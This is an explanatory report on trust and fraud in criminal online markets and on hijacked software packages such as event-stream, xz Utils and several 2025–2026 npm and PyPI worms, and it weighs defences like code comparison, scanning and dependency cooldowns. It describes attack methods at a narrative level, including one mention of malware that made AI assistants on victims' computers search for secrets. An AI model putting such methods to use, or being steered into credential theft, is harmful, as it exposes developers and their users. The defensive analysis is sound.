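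The distributor may not be the one who exploits the infected computers. In 2024, the security company Check Point described a business that spread other criminals' malware through GitHub for a fee. Sophos thinks whoever ran the ischhfd83 repositories may have been a customer of that business, a competitor or someone working alone. A distributor who is paid to deliver malware has even less reason to care about the quality of the tools used as bait.

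There is some evidence of how much such campaigns can earn. In February 2025, Securelist reported on GitVenom, a set of fake GitHub projects that Sophos considers either the same campaign or a close relative. One piece of its malware watched for cryptocurrency addresses that victims had copied and replaced them with the attackers' own to divert payments. In November 2024, one of the attackers' wallets received a lump sum of about 5 bitcoin, then worth about $485,000.

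People infected by a hacking tool or a game cheat may also be slow to complain because they would have to admit what they were downloading, but none of these reports offers evidence of this. Sophos and CloudSEK don't discuss whether victims came forward. Sophos began its investigation because a customer asked about a tool in the news, and YesWeHack found ChocoPoC through a routine check, so neither discovery depended on a complaint. Many victims may have kept quiet because they didn't know they were infected. The criminals who did find the backdoor in Sakura RAT discussed it openly on their forum.

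## How underground markets use ratings, escrow and deposits

A distributor who gives a phishing kit away has no paying customers to lose, but criminals also sell to each other. A buyer who pays a stranger for stolen card numbers or malware can't call the police if nothing arrives, so the forums and websites where criminals trade use ratings, deposits and middlemen who hold the money in place of courts and consumer law. These measures work reasonably well against sellers who take the payment and disappear, but much less well against sellers who deliver a working tool that contains a backdoor.

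### Why buyers' doubts drive out good sellers

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, or "lemon", so they offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then tend not to sell, which lowers the average quality, and buyers reduce their offers again.

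Herley and Florêncio restated the argument with numbers in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). In their example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An owner will sell an item of quality q for any price above q, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5q for it. If buyers could see the quality, every item could sell at a price that suited both sides.

If buyers can't see an item's quality, only owners of items with quality below the price p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. At a price of 0.60, for example, the average quality is 0.30, which is worth 0.45 to buyers. If the price drops to 0.45, owners withdraw the items with quality above 0.45, and the rest are worth only about 0.34 to buyers on average. The same happens at every price, so nothing sells, even though each item has a potential buyer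 who would pay more than its owner wants.

Real used-car markets survive because buyers can learn something from an inspection, and because warranties, laws and dealers' reputations protect them. These markets collapse only if such protections are missing or too weak.

### Why criminal markets ought to fail, and why some don't

Herley and Florêncio, who worked at Microsoft, argued that criminal markets met Akerlof's conditions better than the used-car market does. They wrote about public channels on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old system of text chat rooms, where people advertised stolen cards, phishing kits and hacked computers. Cheats known as *rippers* took payment and delivered nothing, and anyone accused of this could return under a new nickname. In one earlier study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed the standard arithmetic check.

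Herley and Florêncio compare the losses to a tax on every purchase and estimate how high it might be. Suppose a stolen card number sells for $3.50, and a buyer can expect to steal $35 with a genuine one because banks block 90% of the fraud. The buyer wants to double their money to make the risk worthwhile. If rippers supply a share r of the numbers, the buyer's average profit per card is 35 × (1 − r) − 3.50. Setting this equal to 3.50 gives r = 0.8, so four out of five cards would be worthless. Of the $3,500 that buyers spend on a thousand cards, rippers would get $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

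The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If banks blocked 95% of the fraud, the same calculation would give 60% instead of 80%. Herley and Florêncio couldn't check the figure against real trades, because none of the studies they drew on had recorded a completed sale.

"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" accepts that some criminal trade can work. A buyer who finds an honest seller can keep going back and avoid the "ripper tax", the money lost to cheats. The paper therefore predicts two tiers, with organized groups making most of the money and the open channels left to newcomers and the rippers who prey on them.

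In *Then and Now* (2015), Allodi, Corradin and Massacci object that the attack tools sold in criminal markets work and that the losses they cause are real. They accept that the argument holds for chat channels but point out that trade has moved to forums, where users register under a lasting name, old posts remain searchable and moderators can punish cheats.

Researchers have studied such forums through leaked databases. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) used the records of six in *An analysis of underground forums*. Allodi and colleagues rebuilt Carders.de, a mainly German-language forum for stolen cards, from a database that hackers leaked in 2010. It held a year of posts and private messages, about 215,000 records in total. The forum had ratings, ranks, verified sellers and moderators. The researchers reasoned that if these worked, banned users should have had lower ratings than other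 users, and known rippers (scammers) should have received fewer offers to trade. They found that the rules had failed systematically and that buyers could not tell rippers from honest sellers.

The researchers also infiltrated a Russian-language market for attack tools, which they call HackMarket.ru to conceal its identity. Its rules were similar to those of Carders.de, but its administrators enforced them, and trade was very active. The evidence for this market is less systematic because downloading the whole forum would have exposed the researchers. Comparing two markets can't prove that enforcement caused the difference between them, but Carders.de had every visible safeguard and was still full of cheats.

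### What each safeguard is for

*Ratings* let buyers warn each other about sellers who deliver nothing, or something useless. They don't stop a cheat who can switch to a new name after bad ratings, and they don't help buyers choose between new sellers. Several of the other safeguards address these problems.

*Paid membership* makes users pay for each new name. Silk Road, a large drug market that opened in 2011, charged a fee to open a seller's account. A fee deters cheats only if it exceeds what they can earn before the next ban. In *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*, a 2022 study for Sophos, Wixey noticed a couple of serial cheats who had paid to rejoin after a ban and cheated again.

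*Vouching* means that someone with a reputation checks or recommends a seller who has none. According to the security company LevelBlue, forums expect a new seller to approach an administrator, who tests the product before it goes on sale. Carders.de ranked sellers as verified vendors if its staff had checked their goods.

A *deposit* is money that a seller leaves with the forum as a guarantee. If the seller cheats, the forum can use the money to compensate victims, and the seller can't avoid the loss by changing names. Searchlight Cyber, another security company, describes cryptocurrency deposits as one measure forums adopted because hardly anyone verifies members' identities. Trend Micro's *Your word is your bond* reports that a member's rank often depends partly on how much money they can provide to cover incidents.

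In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer accepts the goods. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) describes how this worked on the Silk Road market. The buyer sent the payment to the market, the seller mailed the goods, and the buyer told the market to release the money and left a rating. If the buyer forgot, the market released the money automatically after a set time. This protected buyers from sellers who didn't deliver, and sellers from buyers who didn't pay. On forums, an administrator or a trusted member called a guarantor does the same job, usually for a commission. Some forums ban sellers who refuse to use one.

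*Arbitration* deals with disputes that escrow can't settle alone, such as whether a tool matches its description. Wixey studied it on Exploit and XSS, two long-established Russian-language forums, and on BreachForums, an English-language market for leaked data. A buyer who feels cheated starts a thread, names the seller and posts evidence such as chat logs and payment records. A moderator then gives the seller a deadline to respond, often 24 hours. Few sellers pay voluntarily. Most dispute the claim, leaving the moderator to decide, or stay silent and risk a ban. One Exploit moderator ordered a seller to repay half the amount claimed.

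*Public lists of cheats* warn people outside the original dispute. Exploit has a section called the Black List for confirmed cases, and XSS lists fake marketplaces. Comparitech's *Where do leaked passwords end up* found an escrow service and a section for blacklisting cheats in a leaked database from RAMP, a forum where criminals sold access to company networks. BreachForums also published banned users' email and internet addresses, which made cheating there riskier.

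### What a good rating is worth

Christin collected data from Silk Road almost daily between February and July 2012. Of 184,804 ratings, 97.8% gave a seller four or five stars out of five, and 1.4% gave one or two. In March, the operators replaced the dated ratings for each item with an undated list covering everything a seller offered. Buyers protested that they needed ratings for individual items to be confident in a purchase, and the operators restored the old system within five days.

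The high scores may exaggerate how honest the sellers were. Christin notes that ratings on legal sites are also overwhelmingly positive, with over 99% positive in one study of eBay. Some buyers broke the rules by paying sellers directly instead of through escrow. These deals left no rating, and Christin suspects most of the fraud happened in these deals.

Silk Road let sellers with more than 35 sales and a month's activity ask buyers to release the money before the goods arrived. Of the roughly 21,000 ratings that mentioned early release, 1.6% were one or two stars, close to the rate for all ratings. Christin takes this as a sign that established sellers didn't abuse the privilege. However, buyers who released the money early also left their ratings early and could report non-delivery only by changing them later, so the true failure rate could have been higher.

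*Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that sellers in an underground drug market charged more and sold faster when they had better rating histories than sellers with a bad history or none. This fits the idea that reputation rewards honesty. But sellers with good ratings may also differ in other ways, such as having better drugs, which could explain some of the higher prices.

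Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) avoided this problem in *Dealing with Uncertainty* by studying sellers who suddenly lost their ratings. Two markets, Agora and Evolution, accounted for more than 90% of the online drug trade in 2014 and 2015. When Evolution closed without warning in March 2015, many of its sellers moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts. The researchers recognized them by the encryption keys that sellers publish so buyers can send delivery addresses privately. They could then compare the same seller's prices with and without a good rating.

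After the move, prices fell gradually by up to 9% on average, reached their lowest point after seven to nine weeks and recovered after twelve or thirteen. A new seller takes about the same time to earn a high rating, which suggests that the missing rating caused the fall. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue. Eschenbaum and Liebert also calculate that a good, established seller earns $1,650 a week more than the same seller would with a newcomer's rating. They derived this weekly figure from their estimate of how ratings affect prices and didn't observe it directly.

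Other studies find weaker effects. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports that new sellers' ratings are unrelated to their prices, presumably because a few early reviews reveal little. Sellers with many reviews charge more than sellers with few, whatever their rating. In *The Risk Creates the Reward*, Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025) analyzed 10,465 sales made in 2017 and 2018 by 82 sellers on Silk Road 3.1, a later market. They found no significant effect of ratings on prices for all drugs combined. They also cite a review of earlier research in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them.

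These price studies all cover drugs, which a buyer can at least try. Digital goods made up only 1.1% of the listings Christin found on Silk Road, so the results are a poor guide to what a rating is worth to a malware seller.

### How cheats get around the safeguards

Wixey collected every fraud report on Exploit, XSS and BreachForums that gave an amount of money. The collection covered twelve months for Exploit and XSS, and the period since April 2022 for BreachForums, which opened that month.

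| Forum | Reports | Total claimed | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, open claims | 211 | $1,021,998 | $600 | $160,000 |
| Exploit, Black List | 236 | $863,324 | $500 | $150,000 |
| XSS | 120 | $509,901 | $500 | $160,000 |
| BreachForums | 21 | $143,722 | $200 | $134,000 |

The claimed losses total about $2.5 million, but a few large claims account for much of that. One claim makes up 93% of the BreachForums total, while half the people who complained there claimed $200 or less. Many of the claims are unproven, and moderators later banned some of the accusers for cheating. But the total also leaves out victims who didn't complain or gave no amount. The share of trades that went wrong can't be calculated, because the number of successful trades is unknown.

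The simplest fraud is to take the money and vanish. A ban hardly matters to someone who has already left, though they lose any reputation attached to the account. Escrow would have prevented many of these frauds, but it is usually optional on the forums, and well-known sellers often trade without it. The seller of one of the best-selling items on Silk Road cut its price by 20% shortly before a big sales event in April 2012, then suddenly left. Many buyers had apparently already released their money from escrow. Christin suspects that the seller had built up an excellent reputation in order to exploit it this way.

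Cheats also fake reputations. Wixey describes some who used several accounts to raise their own scores, and others who impersonated a respected member or interrupted a negotiation and posed as the seller. One XSS user staged a trade between two of their own accounts and took it to arbitration, perhaps hoping the forum would pay compensation. Buying someone else's account would have the same effect as faking a reputation, since the rating stays with the account when the owner changes.

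Cheats also abuse vouching. In one scheme, a seller with decent feedback wins the buyer's trust and then recommends a partner to finish the job, after which both disappear with the money. Other cheats impersonate the guarantor, using a form of typosquatting. They register a name on a messaging service that closely resembles the guarantor's, collect the buyer's payment and disappear. Exploit responded with a tool that lets members check whether a guarantor's contact name is genuine.

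Some scammers set up fake markets to collect membership fees. Wixey found a fake copy of a criminal market called Genesis, then nineteen more fake markets by the same person or group, all designed to collect a $100 "activation fee". Other people copied Exploit's login page at misspelled addresses, probably to steal members' passwords or charge them for a fake registration. Criminals who insist on a guarantor when paying unknown sellers may still pay a fake market directly because they think it is the real one.

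### When the people holding the money are the cheats

Escrow moves the buyer's trust from the seller to whoever runs the market. Evolution, the largest drug market of its time, had a reputation for stability and professionalism. In mid-March 2015, it blocked bitcoin withdrawals, blaming technical difficulties, and froze the money in escrow. The site was gone within a week. According to Eschenbaum and Liebert, the operators took an estimated 130,000 bitcoin, then worth about $34 million. Forum discussions from the time suggest that traders took two or three days to start to realize what was happening.

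A market's good reputation makes this kind of theft more profitable because it attracts deposits and escrow payments that the operators can take all at once. Buyers who had used Evolution's escrow to protect themselves from dishonest sellers lost their money too.

In a smaller case, the administrator of BreachForums agreed to pay $10,000 for a Telegram username that resembled the forum's own. The seller had been using it to sell public data. When the seller asked what would prevent the administrator from cheating, the administrator pointed to their own reputation, then took control of the account and never paid. Wixey found no repercussions beyond a reported attempt to knock the forum offline. Other members may have thought that the seller, a known cheat, deserved it.

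Markets also disappear when police close them, as happened to Silk Road and RaidForums, the predecessor of BreachForums. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite research that followed 88 markets between 2011 and 2015 and found that the vast majority were very small and short-lived. When a market closes, its members lose their ratings, and impostors exploit the confusion. After police seized RaidForums in 2022, someone posed as one of its founders and charged people $250 to join a "new RaidForums".

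### What a buyer can't judge even after using a tool

A buyer can judge some goods only by using them, and economists call these *experience goods*. A stolen card number is one, since the buyer soon finds out whether it works. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term *credence qualities* for qualities that a buyer can't judge even through normal use. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the garage replaced a part that still worked.

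A trojaned tool has qualities of both kinds. A phisher who tests a backdoored kit sees that it works but not that it copies the data, so they may give five stars to a seller who is stealing from them. If the raters couldn't have noticed the copying, a thousand ratings are no better evidence against a backdoor than one. Ratings catch non-delivery far more reliably because every victim knows that nothing arrived.

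Herley and Florêncio regard software as an especially bad case for this reason, since any purchased program may have something harmful hidden in it. They find a similar problem with stolen passwords. The buyer wants to be the only one using them, but the seller can sell the same password repeatedly. If the account is empty, the buyer can't easily tell who emptied it. One Exploit user claimed to have caught a seller reselling access to a company's network when the same person offered it to them again under another name.

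Drug buyers seem to rely most on ratings when they have the least other information about quality. Holtkamp and colleagues compared prescription drugs, which a buyer can check against pictures of the genuine pills, with non-prescription drugs such as heroin and cocaine. Better ratings raised the prices of non-prescription drugs relative to prescription drugs. When a seller's score was ten points below average, a typical purchase of non-prescription drugs cost about $69 less than one of prescription drugs, and the gap narrowed as scores rose. This suggests that buyers trusted the ratings, but not that the ratings measured purity, since a buyer may notice a weak drug but miss a dangerous additive.

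Escrow has the same weakness as ratings. The buyer releases the money once the tool has arrived and appears to work, but a backdoor may not be discovered until weeks later, if ever. An administrator who tests a new seller's tool will catch a fake, but will miss a backdoor unless they also read the code or watch what the tool does.

Arbitration can do better, because only one buyer needs the skills to find the backdoor and post the evidence. Wixey found several complaints about backdoors. Users on XSS accused one seller of putting them in products, and users on Exploit accused the author of BitRAT, a remote access trojan, of the same thing. Another buyer, who had paid for a fake copy of the online game Axie Infinity to steal cryptocurrency from its players, complained that a backdoor in it had taken the stolen money. Such complaints warn later buyers, much as the forum discussion of Sakura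 RAT did, but the seller keeps whatever the backdoor has already collected.

### What a seller has to lose

The risk of exposure deters a seller more when exposure is more likely and would end more income. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seller earns 100 per period from honest trade and values each period's income at 0.9 of the one before. The future income is worth 100 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 900 today. If cheating always led to exposure, and exposure ended all future sales, the seller would cheat only for a one-off gain of more than 900.

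Non-delivery comes close to this case because the victim always notices. If a backdoor has only a 5% chance of exposure, the seller's expected loss is 0.05 × 900 = 45, so any gain above 45 makes it worthwhile. If the backdoor brings in money every period and has a 5% chance of exposure each time, the seller comes out ahead by earning more than 45 per period.

A real seller who was exposed would probably lose less than all their future income. The sellers who moved from Evolution to Agora started with no rating and regained their old prices in about three months. If the cheating seller in the illustration could also return under a new name, and lost only 9 per period for three periods, exposure would cost them about 22 instead of 900. Deposits and membership fees matter because they add to this loss. A seller who would also forfeit a deposit of 500 stands to lose about 522, whatever name they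 use next.

Deterrence is also weaker when sellers think the market may close. If they therefore value each period's income at half that of the period before, their future income is worth 100 to them instead of 900. A 5% chance of exposure then deters only cheating that would gain them less than 5.

A free, anonymous distributor has no honest sales, deposit or escrow payment to lose. Even if exposure were certain, the distributor would only have to open another account, so almost any gain would make a backdoor worthwhile. But the phishers on Telegram who hand out free kits as samples hope to sell paid versions later, and they could lose those customers if someone discovered a backdoor in a sample.

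## Trusted software packages taken over by attackers

An attacker on a package registry can avoid having to build trust by taking over a project that people already use. Many of these users don't know that they depend on the project. By comparison, a seller who starts under a new name on a criminal market needs months to regain buyers' trust.

### Why one poisoned package reaches so many users

A package manager automatically fetches a program's *dependencies*, which are the packages it needs and any packages those need in turn. A modern application has hundreds or thousands of dependencies, and its own developers wrote only a small part of its code, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022).

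Developers also tend to accept a range of versions rather than an exact one. On npm, a caret before a version number allows later compatible versions, so "^3.3.5" covers 3.3.6 and 3.9.0 but not 4.0.0. Projects can then receive bug fixes without anyone requesting them, but they can also receive a malicious version whose number falls within the range. A *lockfile*, which records the exact versions a project last used, prevents these unrequested updates until someone updates the lockfile or installs a package outside the project.

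### event-stream, given to a stranger

event-stream is an npm package that helps programs process data piece by piece. In 2018 it had about 1.5 million downloads a week, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it. Its maintainer was an experienced developer with over 450 packages to look after.

Between early August and early September, a GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to help with event-stream. The user proposed adding a feature that someone had asked about three years earlier, and the maintainer handed over full publishing rights. After several harmless changes, right9ctrl released version 3.3.6 on September 9 with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, and allowed any compatible later version of it. flatmap-stream was harmless until October 5, when version 0.1.1 came out with malicious code. Every project that specified event-stream "^3.3.5" could now receive both releases.

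Meanwhile, right9ctrl had removed the dependency and released event-stream 4.0.0. Anyone who checked the newest version would have found nothing suspicious, while projects that accepted only 3.x versions stayed on the dangerous one. This may well have been the purpose of the release.

The target was Copay, an app for storing bitcoin. The attacker encrypted the harmful code so that only Copay's build process could unlock it, and it ran only when the developers were preparing a version for release. It then became part of the app on customers' phones and computers. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* describes it as stealing account data and private keys from accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Arvanitis and colleagues went through the code line by line and found that it sent account details regardless of the balance and applied these minimums only to the keys.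 Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 had contained the code.

Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports 8 million downloads before the backdoor was discovered. Almost none of these did any harm, because the malicious code stayed encrypted everywhere except at Copay.

The attack was exposed because the attacker used an outdated encryption function. On October 29, a developer who used nodemon, a different tool, reported an unexpected warning that this function was obsolete. Three weeks later, someone traced the warning to its source, suspected an attack and reported it to the event-stream project. npm removed flatmap-stream on November 26, 52 days after the malicious version appeared.

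CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* explains that flatmap-stream's files on GitHub looked harmless and that the extra code was only in the package on npm, which didn't require the two to match. Comparing the package with its public source could have revealed the extra code on the first day.

### xz Utils, earned over two years

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and Linux systems use it widely. Lasse Collin, who had designed the file format with others' help, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project.

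Jia Tan sent a first small improvement in October 2021 and more over the following months, all apparently harmless. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was waiting too long for approval. A second person, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and Ens suggested that he pass the project on. Many of the email addresses involved have never been found anywhere else, even in leaked databases, so they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

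By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". Jia Tan began adding changes directly in December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that automatically tests the project for bugs.

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan hid the backdoor in the project's test files, where reviewers expect unreadable data, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. The backdoor affected the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely on Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux systems. Anyone with the right key could run any command on an affected server without logging in. The attacker could have chosen victims later from a huge number of servers, whereas the event-stream attack targeted one company's customers.

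Over the next month, Jia Tan struggled to keep the backdoor working and hidden. On February 29, a developer proposed a change to make Linux systems leaner, which would have cut the link between xz and the login program. A few days later, testers at the Linux company Red Hat started seeing memory errors. Jia Tan published a fix that did nothing and then quietly altered the backdoor to stop the errors. Version 5.6.1 followed on March 9, and more people with no other trace on the internet urged Debian to adopt it, which it did on March 27.

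The next day, the developer Andres Freund privately warned Debian. A day later, Freund (2024) publicly described the discovery in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Remote logins on test versions of Debian had been using a lot of processor time, and a memory-checking tool had reported errors. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the backdoor was in xz itself. Part of it was in the release archives but not in the public source.

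The backdoor had been available for 33 days when Freund reported it. It had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

### Ultralytics and the worms of 2025

Few attackers spend two years earning access, because a stolen password or token gives it to them immediately. A *token* is a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password, for example to publish a new version automatically.

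Between December 4 and 7, 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used AI library for Python, on PyPI. The attacker produced the first two by tampering with the project's automated build process on GitHub, and published the other two using a PyPI token that the project had failed to cancel after the first break-in. All four installed a program that used the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency for the attacker. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

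According to *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), one user reported that the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub, and another complained that their processor was running at 100%. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found no flaw in the registry itself.

Attackers in 2025 were more interested in credentials and money. That August, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected server keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets from thousands of developers within four to five hours. The malware also tried to use AI assistants installed on the victims' computers to search for more secrets.

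On September 8, an attacker used phishing to take control of 18 npm packages with over 2 billion combined weekly downloads. UNU's *The Largest npm Supply Chain Attack* says the malware targeted cryptocurrency transactions. A week later, a *worm* (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared. According to Trend Micro, it stole tokens for cloud services, searched for other secrets and spread to further accounts. A maintainer who installs a package infected by such a worm can unknowingly distribute more infected packages. When the worm returned in November, Socket counted 834 compromised packages.

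### The incidents of 2026

On March 31, 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to fetch data from the web. One was for users of the current version and the other, published within 39 minutes of it, was for users of an older line. Both pulled in another package that installed malware, and both were gone within hours. Similar attacks had hit Telnyx and LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs access to many companies' AI models, earlier that month. *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) credits the security companies Socket and Endor Labs with discovering the Telnyx attack.

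TeamPCP, the group in that headline, has also been blamed for Mini Shai-Hulud, a new version of the worm. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cautions that the worm's source code is now public, so anyone competent could repeat the attack. In August, Amazon linked four other npm attacks to a North Korean group known as Sapphire Sleet (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*).

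Attackers took over packages from well-known publishers as well as volunteers. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, reported in June that attackers had put backdoors in 32 packages published under Red Hat's official name to steal credentials for cloud services and for the automated systems that build software.

The largest attack of the year was ChainDrop, another variant of the worm. It started on August 4, when an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of keyv and cacheable, two packages for storing data. Microsoft found more than 400 infected packages from unrelated publishers. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* also reports that the security company Aikido found at least 868 packages and over 1,380 versions. The two billion figure in the headline of Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits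 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, is the packages' normal traffic, and nobody has shown that anything like two billion computers installed the infected versions. The infected package that Unit 42 analyzed still contained the genuine code its users expected.

ChainDrop typically ran from an installation script. npm 12, released only a month earlier, blocks such scripts by default, so it should have protected developers who had already upgraded and hadn't approved the package's scripts.

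Two later attacks on PyPI used malicious code that ran whenever Python started, rather than installation scripts. In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM for the second time that year. Version 1.107.0 stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services, among other things, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), explains that the code could therefore act even if the user never opened LiteLLM. The other attack, on November 17, compromised two versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that they stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for build systems. The attacker released both versions within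 33 minutes, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

In most of these incidents, the attackers mainly wanted credentials. An attacker can use a developer's tokens to get into a company's servers and to take over other packages.

### How many malicious packages appear, and how long they last

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) was the first large manual study of malicious packages. They found reports of 469 packages and obtained the code of 174, published between 2015 and 2019. These 174 were available for a mean of 209 days and a median of 67 before they were publicly reported, and one that had taken over an abandoned project lasted 1,216 days. About 61% imitated the name of another package, and the second most common method was taking over an existing package.

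The average is probably too high for malicious packages in general. Registries had usually deleted the packages by the time the researchers looked for them, so the researchers relied on copies from mirrors and archives. A package that stayed up for months was more likely to have been copied than one that stayed up for an hour.

Three research teams have since tested their detectors on PyPI's uploads, and their results allow a rough estimate of how often new malicious packages appear there.

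| Study | Period | Malicious packages found | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* | 39 days, 2024–2025 | 113 | 2.9 |
| *One Detector Fits All* | 37 days | About 92 | 2.5 |
| *Cutting the Gordian Knot* | Three months | 219 | 2.4 |

These are minimum figures because *MalGuard* (2025) and *One Detector Fits All* (2025) count only what their detectors caught, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) leaves out packages already in two public databases. The 219 packages it counts had 39,420 downloads in the three months. The same team also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirror sites that copy PyPI, so a package may still be available after PyPI removes it.

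Most malicious packages are new and have few users, whereas an attacker who takes over a project gets all of its users at once. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted takeovers in GitHub's database of npm malware from April 2023 to September 2026. It included packages with at least three clean versions that were at least 30 days older than the first malicious one. The 1,654 packages that qualified had 4,229 malicious versions but came from only 33 incidents. Sixteen incidents involved a single package each. The other 17 were waves of attacks in quick succession and account for about 99% of the packages. A yearly count of infected packages therefore depends mostly on whether a worm spread that year.

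Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, dating from 2018 to the axios attack and involving 41 malicious releases in total. Half of the releases were online for less than about 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed online longer than two and a half days.

The detection times of months and hours come from different kinds of packages, so they don't show that detection has sped up. Ohm and colleagues studied mainly impostors, which can go unnoticed because hardly anyone uses them, while Santos-Grueiro studied well-known packages that many people watch. Obscure packages still survive for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one on PyPI that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, October 2026) reports on eight npm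 packages from a campaign that had been running since August 2023.

### Three ways to examine a package

The simplest check is to compare a release with its public source. This would have raised questions about flatmap-stream and xz, and it did expose the tampering with Ultralytics. But legitimate releases also differ from their source. Developers often compress JavaScript by removing spaces and shortening names, which makes it nearly unreadable, and projects like xz routinely add generated files to their archives. Jia Tan's extra file looked like one of these. The comparison also finds nothing if the attacker puts the malicious code in the public source, which an intruder with a maintainer's access can do.

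A second approach is to analyze the code for suspicious features, such as commands that collect passwords or contact an unknown server. A program can do this for every upload, but harmless packages have such features too. One such program, MalGuard, flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages it checked, and reviewers cleared 31 of the 144. Twenty-five were demonstrations uploaded as tests, and six were pranks.

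The acceptable false positive rate depends on who reviews the flagged packages. *One Detector Fits All* tuned its detector to wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless packages on PyPI, which gave reviewers two false alarms a day. At 10%, they would have had about 250. A large company that used only 1,596 packages could use the 10% setting because it produced only slightly more than one false alarm a day.

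Attackers can also make their code hard to analyze. Nearly half of the packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection contained disguised code. Arvanitis and colleagues think that conventional analysis would probably have missed the event-stream attack because the harmful code was encrypted.

The third option is to run the package on an isolated computer and record what it does, as Cova and colleagues did with phishing kits. This can miss a malicious package because, unlike a kit, which has to send its email eventually, a package can stay inactive until it reaches the right victim. Of the 174 packages, 41% checked for a condition before acting, such as the operating system or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. A test of flatmap-stream would have shown nothing unless the tester was building Copay for release, and the xz backdoor did nothing until it received a message that only its owner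 could send.

Even so, both attacks had unintended side effects. The warning and the slow logins appeared on ordinary users' machines, although the backdoors weren't doing anything to those users. Neither discovery came from a search for malware, and an attacker who chose the function more carefully, or wrote a faster backdoor, might have stayed hidden much longer.

### Waiting before installing a new version

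Most malicious versions of popular packages disappear within days, so users can avoid them by setting their package manager to ignore any version younger than a minimum age. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison (2025) credits the developer William Woodruff with naming and arguing for this strategy.

Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on the 41 reconstructed releases. A strict delay of one day would have kept out 36 of them, and seven days would have kept out 40. The test included only publicly documented attacks, so it can't show how well a delay would work against undetected ones. It also included only attacks that used stolen credentials. A week's delay would not have stopped event-stream or xz, whose malicious versions were available for 52 and 33 days.

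Package managers adopted the idea quickly. Willison lists several that added a delay setting between October 2025 and April 2026, including npm and PyPI's standard installer, pip. In *package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) relays Python developer Seth Larson's request that every tool offer one, to give people time to respond to automated attacks. An alternative installer for npm packages, pnpm, now waits one day by default before installing a new version, but still installs a newer version if no older one fits. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has a similar setting. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

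Some developers object to the whole approach. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) concedes only that delays are easy to set up and doubts that they solve the problem. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that users who wait are hoping that users who don't will get hacked first and raise the alarm, and that if everyone waited, nobody would be left to do so. In *A Cooldown Is Not a Sourcing Strategy*, Rivera (2026) recommends using delays but points out that they depend on someone else finding the malware, and that a patient attacker can wait too.

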